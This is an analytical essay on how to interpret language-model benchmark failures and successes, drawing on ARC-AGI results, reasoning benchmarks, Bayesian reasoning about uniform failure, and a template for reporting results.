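The Standard score also depends on how well a model takes notes. ARC Prize noticed that Astra invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the controls and its plans. Part of Astra's lead over earlier models on the Standard harness may come from better notes rather than better play, but the published scores don't show how much.

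Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that these figures come from different harnesses and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol, so the harness doesn't account for the whole rise.

Strands Agents, a software vendor, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with 30.16% officially. If that is right, a model from July could already play almost perfectly. But the company was promoting its own product, and the result is weaker evidence of the model's ability if the software did part of the work.

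### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a clearer case in one respect, because competition entries must run under strict limits on computation. People with no prior training can solve all of its puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. A year later four teams passed 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25%. The system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Greater spending is therefore unlikely to be the main reason scores rose.

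Competitors, however, build their systems for these particular puzzles, and that alone can raise scores a lot. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on nothing but ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 another model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It had 76 million parameters, very few for a language model. Neither model could have answered an ordinary question about tax or trees, so a good score on these puzzles doesn't require broad ability.

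Commercial models may also have trained on ARC data. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own analysis, mentions evidence of this. Models receive the grids as digits that each stand for a colour, and they used the right colours without being told which digit meant which colour. They had evidently seen the format before, though not necessarily the secret test puzzles.

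The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3. Between March and September a company could have written thousands of similar games and trained its models on them, and outsiders would not know. OpenAI cites a user's demonstration as a sign of wider ability. In it, Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. That is some evidence, although Sol may have learned from the great deal that people have written about the first game. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

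### Longer reasoning

The 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were difficult for the models of 2022, but by June 2024 Claude 3.5 had scored 93.1% on them. Some of the tasks were easier than they looked. Thirteen offered five options or fewer, and in one that asked models to name a shape, the answer was "triangle" whenever the drawing instructions contained three line commands.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced every task with a harder one that needs similar skills. In one, the model must sort words by an alphabet in which *r* and *p* have changed places. In another, similar to the exceptions battery, the model is given a board game with conflicting rules, told which rule takes precedence, and must work out what follows. The best general-purpose model answered 23.9% of the questions correctly, and the best model trained to reason at length answered 54.2%. Kazemi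 and colleagues concluded that robust general reasoning remained a challenge.

Those scores are from 2025 and don't show whether the weakness lasted. The conclusion depended heavily on the type of model tested, since anyone who had tested only general-purpose models would have seen less than half the performance that was already possible. But reasoning models differ from general-purpose ones both in their training and in how much they compute before answering, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two helped.

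The way Kazemi and colleagues average the tasks in their main chart also needs care. They use the harmonic mean, which for *n* scores is

*n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*xₙ*)

A single very low score drags down a harmonic mean. A model with 60% on 22 tasks and 1% on the last would have an ordinary average of 57% but a harmonic mean of 17%. This suits a benchmark that rewards all-round ability. Separate task scores are better for identifying uniform failure, because one bad task can lower the harmonic mean enough to make a model look weak everywhere.

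ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show the effect of extra reasoning more clearly, because only the effort setting changes. Longer reasoning helped a great deal on the Standard harness, where Astra kept losing its earlier thoughts. It scored 35.2% there with reasoning off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, Astra could keep its earlier thoughts and scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so longer reasoning hardly helped.

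On the Standard harness, the run at maximum reasoning effort cost about $26,000, while the run with reasoning off cost about $50,000, presumably because a player with a good plan makes fewer useless moves. "More computation" can thus mean more thought before each move or more computation in total, and in this case more thought before each move went with less computation in total.

### New rules and separate facts

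*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) uses tasks meant to be simple but unfamiliar. They are based on *finite automata*, imaginary machines that read a string one letter at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the string depending on the state they end in. The set of strings a machine accepts is its language. Gupta and colleagues drew three-state machines at random from the 78,786 that exist, so that the selection would not favor well-known patterns.

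In one task, a 1 or a 0 after each letter shows whether the machine would accept the string so far, and the model has to supply the last digit. Suppose the machine accepts strings with an even number of *a*s:

a0 b0 c0 a1 b1 c1 a0 a1 b1 b1 c1 c1 a0 a?

There are six *a*s, so the answer is 1. An *n-gram* program, one of the oldest kinds of language model, gets this right without counting. It takes the last few symbols, here 1, a, 0, a, finds the same sequence earlier in the string, and copies the symbol that came next. In the other task, the model is given 30 accepted strings and has to complete a new one.

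Gupta and colleagues tested 25 language models, the newest of which was GPT-5. They reported that the models did worse than the n-gram programs on these tasks, with or without step-by-step reasoning. They concluded that language models can't generalise to entirely new language reasoning tasks.

This conclusion goes further than the results. The main prompts did not tell the models that a simple grammar generated the strings, whereas the n-gram programs were written specifically for this task. Gupta and colleagues think the models were sophisticated enough that this did not matter. They also cite work by Ekin Akyürek and others in which transformers trained on strings from such machines learned new languages of this kind better than n-gram programs did. The architecture can therefore do the task, so the failure must have come from the models' training or from how the test presented the problem.

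GPT-5 has since had several successors, and the study's results don't show how they would do. Astra's success in working out the rules of unfamiliar games makes the broad conclusion hard to defend for newer models. However, a player can test a guess by making a move, while a model reading these strings has only the examples it is given.

Two-hop questions are another case in which the first conclusion was too broad. To say where the composer of *The Four Seasons* was born, a model has to identify Vivaldi and then recall that he was born in Venice. It can write down "Vivaldi" first if it is allowed to write out its reasoning, but otherwise it must link the two facts internally. In 2024 Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on invented facts, with the two facts needed for each question in separate documents. Without written reasoning the models did no better than chance,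 and the researchers suggested that language models lacked a general capability for such questions.

A later version of the paper reported that models could succeed when only one of the facts was invented and they had learned the other in ordinary training. It concluded that language models can do two-hop reasoning without writing it out, and warned that artificial experiments can produce spurious failures. Changing the mix of facts was enough to overturn the first conclusion, without a new generation of models. Models still failed when both facts were invented, so the failure, like the reversal curse, was real but narrower than it had first seemed.

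### From failing everywhere to a built-in limit

In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), Song, Han and Goodman call a failure *fundamental* if it affects many different kinds of task and usually stems from the model's architecture. They distinguish these failures from limitations in one area of application, and from robustness problems, where a model does well until someone makes a small change to the question. They class limited working memory as fundamental, and report explanations that attribute it to the way a model's attention spreads out over complex tasks and to its training to predict the next token.

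Whether a failure is fundamental depends on how widely a model fails and why, and testing across many domains gives evidence only about how widely it fails. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly across ARC-AGI-3 and seemed to have a poor memory. Its score tripled, with no change to its architecture, once the software stopped deleting what the model had worked out. A researcher who has seen a model fail in every domain therefore needs separate evidence about the cause, such as a change of architecture that fixes the problem, before calling the failure fundamental.

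Some failures have narrowed without disappearing. Song and colleagues describe how GPT-3 largely failed tests of whether it could work out what other people believe, while GPT-4o and o1-mini passed many of the standard tests but still made mistakes when the wording changed slightly. A record of only passes and failures would show this partial improvement as a complete reversal.

Kaj Sotala argued in a 2025 forum essay, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, that models' failures on a handful of simple tasks pointed to a general inability to cope with anything new. He gave five models a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three board, and all of them made illegal moves. GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves, but the shortest solution has 15. In a story he was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet and later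 touched an item in its pocket as if she were still wearing it. Sotala reasoned that models that could do so much else should be able to handle such things.

His own essay contains evidence against that reading of the puzzle. When he asked Claude in general terms how to solve such puzzles and then gave it the same board, it wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. A commenter who tried the puzzle using only text, without drawings or copying, kept losing track of the pieces much as the models had. The same commenter found that o3, a newer model, solved it by writing a search program. The models could evidently find a suitable method but often didn't use it, and people also find it hard to keep track of a board in text.

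Sotala was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but lowered that to 30% at most after the discussion. He also wrote that if later models passed all of his examples, this would not be evidence of progress towards general intelligence, because AI companies might read the essay and train their models on them. That worry is reasonable for the published examples, but if it were applied to every later success, only failures could count as evidence. Testing models on new, unpublished puzzles of the same kind would avoid this problem.

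### Which failures get fixed

The well-known reversals are a biased sample because they come from tests that attract a lot of effort. ARC Prize offered $2 million in prizes for 2026, Faisal reports that 8,466 teams entered its competitions, and companies advertise their scores on the tests. Random three-state languages get far less effort, so a weakness there could last for years without anyone working on it, or disappear without anyone noticing.

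How people choose tests adds to the bias. ARC Prize designs each version of its test to measure what people can do and current AI can't, so early scores are very low by design. News outlets also report when a new model passes a famous test, but few people publish that it still fails an obscure one.

Sotala's essay includes a few obscure failures. One person he quotes had a private reasoning test and reported that GPT-4.5 failed it in the same way as all the models before it. Another had written ten logic problems about two years earlier. DeepSeek's model solved two of them, and o3-mini solved three. These are anecdotes, and nobody had checked how well people do on the ten problems, but they suggest that failures may last longer when nobody is trying to fix them.

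To get a fairer estimate, researchers could draw failures at random from the public collection that Song and colleagues maintain, and test current models on the original questions and new ones with the same structure. They should also retest the old models, where still available, with better prompts, more room to reason and a harness that keeps their memory. The current models' scores would show how often failures last, and the retests would show how often the original verdict was wrong.

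## How to read a uniform failure

A model that fails in all 12 domains of the exceptions battery may lack the capability, lack the facts, or have met an obstacle common to all of them. To compare these explanations using Bayes' rule, researchers give each one a starting probability, multiply it by the chance of a uniform failure if that explanation were true, and divide each product by the sum of the three products. The inputs in this example are illustrative guesses.

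| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of uniform failure | Product | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 66% |
| Missing knowledge | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3% |
| Shared obstacle | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 31% |

The 5% chance for missing knowledge is generous unless the gaps cluster, as they may in a small model.

Testing many domains has nearly ruled out missing knowledge as the explanation, lowering its probability from 40% to 3%. The odds of a missing capability over a shared obstacle have barely changed, from 2 to 1 before the test to 2.1 to 1 after it, because either would produce zeros in every domain. Testing more domains wouldn't help much. Even if it ruled out missing knowledge altogether, the probability of a missing capability would rise only to 68%.

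Now suppose the researchers work through the elicitation checklist, which would have overcome a shared obstacle 80% of the time, and the model still fails. Only a fifth of the obstacle's 0.18 survives, or 0.036, and the probability of a missing capability becomes

0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02 + 0.036) ≈ 87%

This result depends heavily on the 80%:

| Chance that elicitation would overcome an obstacle | Missing capability | Shared obstacle |
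|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 31% |
| 50% | 78% | 18% |
| 80% | 87% | 8% |
| 95% | 93% | 2% |

Researchers who have tried only two prompts should not claim the 87% figure. To estimate their own, they could have a colleague hide faults, such as a low token limit, in the set-up of a model that can do the task. They would then count how often the checklist restores the model's score.

The calculation also assumes that elicitation can't supply a missing capability, but fine-tuning on full items might. If fine-tuning would have taught the capability half the time to a model that lacked it, continued failure also counts against the missing-capability explanation, and the 87% falls to 77%. Failure after heavy training can therefore be weaker evidence about what the original model lacked than failure after better prompts, although it is better evidence of how hard the capability is to teach.

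### Four conclusions from the same zeros

The same 240 zeros can lead people to conclusions of very different strength:

1. This set-up fails, meaning the model with this prompt, harness, token limit and scoring rule.
2. This model lacks the capability.
3. This training method does not produce the capability from this kind of data.
4. This kind of system cannot have the capability.

The battery's results are almost enough to show that the set-up fails. Researchers only have to confirm that the items and the grading are sound, and report how high the true success rate could still be. But the same model may do much better in a different set-up. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, a harness from the company Poetiq that repeatedly refines a model's answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at almost 40 times the cost per puzzle.

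Before concluding from the failure that the model lacks the capability, researchers have to address rival explanations. *Deflating Deflationism* accepts this inference only if the failure has no equally good explanation that is compatible with the model having the capability. In the illustrative calculation, a shared obstacle is a serious rival explanation at 31% and a weak one at 8%.

Anyone interpreting a uniform failure also has to identify the right capability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark's games as isolating abstract reasoning, but also says players must explore an unfamiliar interface, infer rules from sparse feedback, recover from wrong assumptions and carry lessons from one level to the next. A model that was bad at any one of these could fail every game, and its score wouldn't show which skill it lacked.

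Control tasks can rule out particular obstacles. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder infers that neither seeing the game nor the format for sending moves was the bottleneck. That seems fair, at least for those games, but there could still have been other obstacles, such as the deleted reasoning that held GPT-5.6 Sol back.

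A single model may fail because of its size or an unlucky training run, so a conclusion about a training method needs evidence from more than one model. Researchers should train several models the same way on text they can search, and vary how often the text demonstrates the capability.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did something close to this with models of 100 million parameters. A program generated arithmetic problems as networks of quantities that depend on one another, then turned them into stories set in, for example, a zoo or a school. The same network could appear in either setting, so the tasks were matched. The researchers pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 20 steps in one setting but only two-step problems in the other, and varied how many of the latter they included.

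All the models then received the same reinforcement learning, with half of the problems from each setting. Models with none or only 0.1% of their pretraining data from the less familiar setting failed to transfer their skill to it. Models with 1% solved even 20-step problems there, getting every step right in at least one of 128 attempts. Someone who had tested only the 0.1% models might have concluded that reinforcement learning can't transfer this skill, although it can when slightly more of the pretraining data comes from the less familiar setting.

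The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with up to ten steps. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, just beyond that range, reliably extended what the models could do. If fine-tuning fails to help, the examples may have been too hard for the model to learn from.

Failed test batteries, however many, cannot show that a kind of system is incapable of something, because each battery tests particular models with particular training. Showing that requires an argument from how such systems work, such as the limit on how much a language model can compute before it produces its first token, and evidence that the tasks exceed that limit. A single success by any system of that kind refutes the claim. For instance, transformers that learned languages from finite automata showed that the architecture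 could do what 25 language models had done badly.

### Why a model might fail after so much training

A person who had read for thousands of lifetimes and still couldn't apply an exception to an exception would be very strange. Whether the same failure is strange in a language model depends on how these models learn, and researchers disagree about that.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a system's skill has to be judged against its prior knowledge and experience. He imagined a program that stores past situations and responds to a new one with the action stored for the most similar. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game, but more data would increase only its skill, not its ability to generalise. His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of practice. Within days of the public being able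 to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, taking into account how much the new tasks differ from those it has seen. He designed his ARC puzzles to limit both prior knowledge and experience. They require only what he calls Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple counting, which children typically acquire before age four, and each puzzle comes with only a few examples.

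Chollet aimed his argument at impressive scores, but it also applies to failures. On this view, data can produce skill, yet a model can train on trillions of tokens and still fail in every domain. A shopper, by contrast, can learn how nested exceptions work from one returns policy. The natural explanation for the model's failure is then weak generalisation. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes a related point about the companies that build practice environments to teach models to use web browsers or Excel. He argues that nobody would need to build in such skills one by one if models were close to learning as people do.

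The weak point is the size of the budget, because trillions of tokens may contain very little relevant experience. The definition is also open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that.

Recent results count against the view that weak generalisation is permanent. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to learn a game. But with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. Actions in the game, however, don't include whatever the model practised in training, which is the experience Chollet most wants to count.

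Other researchers put more weight on the data. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, jbetker (2023), an OpenAI employee, wrote after training many models that they approximate their datasets "to an incredible degree". If models learn mainly what their data demonstrate, a model may fail in every domain because its data lacked demonstrations of the task. The experiment with stories in two settings supports this view, since a small change in pretraining data turned failure into success. *Procedural Pretraining* also reports that sequences generated by simple algorithms can give models capabilities that ordinary text had not given them, and that the benefits persist after further fine-tuning.

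Andrew Ng writes in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that after companies had used nearly all the open text on the web, they had to find or generate data for each niche and build simulated environments for particular tasks. Ng agrees with Chollet that people generalise much further from much less, but he expects the piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress.

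The data view is hard to test if people apply it only after seeing the results. They can always say that a model failed because its data lacked demonstrations, or passed because the data contained them. The view makes a prediction only if someone counts the demonstrations before seeing the results.

More radically, there may be no single capability that the model lacks. Handling exceptions might involve one set of habits in tax law, another in grammar and another in chess. An experienced tax adviser, for example, may be bad at the exceptions in German grammar. People often struggle to carry a skill from one subject to another, so this need not be peculiar to machines. Failure in all 12 domains would then be 12 separate failures without a common cause.

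Some training experiments fit this picture. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Scores in mathematics, coding and science improved readily after training in other domains. Scores for solving logic puzzles, predicting what a program would do and answering questions about tables improved meaningfully only after training in the same domain. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that logic training raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while most other training left it near 30%.

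But both papers suggest that pretraining had covered the stubborn domains less, which is also what the data view predicts. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) offers more direct evidence that reasoning differs between subjects. It classifies the steps in models' reasoning and compares how often each kind occurs, using the Jeffreys divergence:

Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of one kind of step in two domains, and the divergence is zero when both domains have the same mixture of steps. It was 0.18 between mathematics and coding, but 0.69 between coding and knowledge-heavy tasks. Domains with different mixtures could still draw on the same underlying abilities.

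A uniform failure on matched tasks is also some evidence against the idea that models learn a separate skill in each domain. If a model had an independent 50% chance of having learned to handle exceptions in each domain, it would fail in all 12 only once in 4,096 cases. If the chance were 5%, it would fail in all 12 about 54% of the time. So the idea fits only if the skill is rare in every domain, and the obvious explanation for that would be a shortage of demonstrations.

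### The result that would divide these views

The most useful result would show whether practice in a few domains improves performance in the others. Suppose researchers have an open model that fails in all 12 domains and whose training text they can search for nested exceptions. They train it on worked examples from botany, music and chess, then test it in the other nine domains with the facts supplied. They also give the same examples to volunteers unfamiliar with such rules.

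| Result | View it supports |
|---|---|
| The original text had few demonstrations, and a few dozen examples bring success in all 12 domains. | The data lacked demonstrations, and the model generalises well once it has some. |
| The model improves only in the three practised domains, while people improve in all 12. | The model generalises weakly, as Chollet's argument suggests. |
| The model and the people both improve only in the domains they practised. | The capability is a bundle of separate skills. |
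| The model doesn't improve even in the practised domains. | None of them yet. The training may have failed, or an obstacle may remain. |

A model that succeeded in all 12 domains would also support Chollet's argument if it needed a million examples and people needed only ten, so the number of examples matters as much as the final score.

The published evidence is mixed. In contrast to Cheng and colleagues, *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on logic tasks improved results on "cognition" tasks by 13.3%, and that training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, although the games training had little success at games. Such gains could come from a shared reasoning skill or from better general habits, such as finishing an answer in the required form. Similarly, a lack of transfer may only mean that the problems in each domain need different skills.

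Matched tasks avoid that difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tests the same procedures written as code, as graphs and in ordinary language. Models that had learned a procedure in one form often did much worse in another. Yet in the experiment with stories, skill carried over between settings once the models had seen simple examples of both. The models seem able to transfer a procedure if they already have some grounding in the new setting. That favours a mixture of the data view and Chollet's over the idea that skills are wholly separate. However, the story experiment used tiny models, and changing a problem's form differs from changing its subject.

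### Patchy failure and uniform success

If a model passes in seven domains and fails in five, the likely causes differ from those of a uniform failure. Reliable success in botany shows that the model can handle nested exceptions about trees. It also makes a shared obstacle unlikely, because a broken answer format would have lowered the botany scores too. The most likely causes are missing facts and poor wording in the other five domains. Researchers should first supply the facts in those domains. If the scores don't rise, that supports the idea of separate skills for each domain.

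A model's failures can also depend on the correct answer instead of the domain. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that most of 29 models were biased towards answering "yes" or "no" whatever the question. A model that always answers "yes" gets every valid inference right and every invalid one wrong, so if the two kinds are equally common, it scores 50%, the same as expected from random guessing. Only nine models cleared a "competence floor" based on random answering, which the benchmark uses to expose this bias. In a yes-or-no version of the exceptions battery, researchers should therefore report separate scores for questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, as well as for each domain.

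Uniform success is easier to interpret than uniform failure, because reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show a capability. Success across many domains makes it unlikely that the model knew only one subject well. But tests in different domains can share aids as well as obstacles. A shared aid could be a leaked answer key, a shortcut that works in every domain, or a harness that does part of the work. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model wrote its own maze solver and other programs to play the games. The foundation describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

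Success in every tested domain also doesn't show how far the capability extends. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the model is impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can build models of unfamiliar games. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Researchers can test robustness with new wording, longer lists and domains outside the original 12. Chollet would also ask how much practice the success required, which no score can show.

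### Reporting a failure

A report of a uniform failure should give readers enough detail to test the rival explanations themselves, because a score of zero doesn't show how the attempts failed. In Yang and Hou's tests, some attempts ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, which is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer.

How a model fails also matters. Vira and Harris describe a geometry task on which a model reasoned correctly about most of the problem but produced a four-sided region instead of a five-sided one. On another task, a model declared the problem computationally infeasible and returned nothing. Both count as failures, but the geometry answer shows some of the ability being tested, while returning nothing gives little evidence about it.

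The template below uses invented results for the exceptions battery. In this example, the researchers have tried everything on the elicitation checklist except fine-tuning, so the conclusion can use the 87% from the calculation.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability and threshold | Applying a rule with an exception and an exception to the exception. The researchers set a threshold of 80% complete answers before testing. |
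| Model and set-up | Model M, June version, with the exact prompt and harness published and a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. |
| Domains and items | Twelve domains, chosen at random within library classes, with 20 matched items in each. |
| Main result | 0 of 240 correct. The 95% upper bound is 1.2% if items are independent, 6% with a correlation of 0.2 within domains, and 22% with a correlation of 1. |
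| Easy items | 233 of 240 correct, so the model can read the question and answer in the required form. |
| Knowledge | 0 of 240 with the facts supplied, and 0 of 20 with invented terms. |
| Kinds of failure | 238 attempts gave a readable list and two ran out of tokens. In 201 lists, the model applied the first exception and ignored the second, so it sorted four of the six cases correctly. |
| Checks on the test | Volunteers solved 94% of the items with the facts in front of them. Specialists checked the answer key, and the grader accepted known correct answers. |
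| Elicitation | Five prompts, examples of easy items, multiple-choice answers, four times the token limit, a second harness, a code tool and ten attempts per item. No reliable success on new items. |
| Not tried | Fine-tuning, and looking for the procedure inside the model. |
| Conclusion | The set-up fails. Model M probably lacks the capability, with a probability of about 87% on the illustrative inputs, before counting the easy items and supplied facts. The results support no conclusion about its training method or about language models in general. |
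| What would overturn it | Reliable success by the same version of Model M on new items, under conditions that don't teach it the second exception. |
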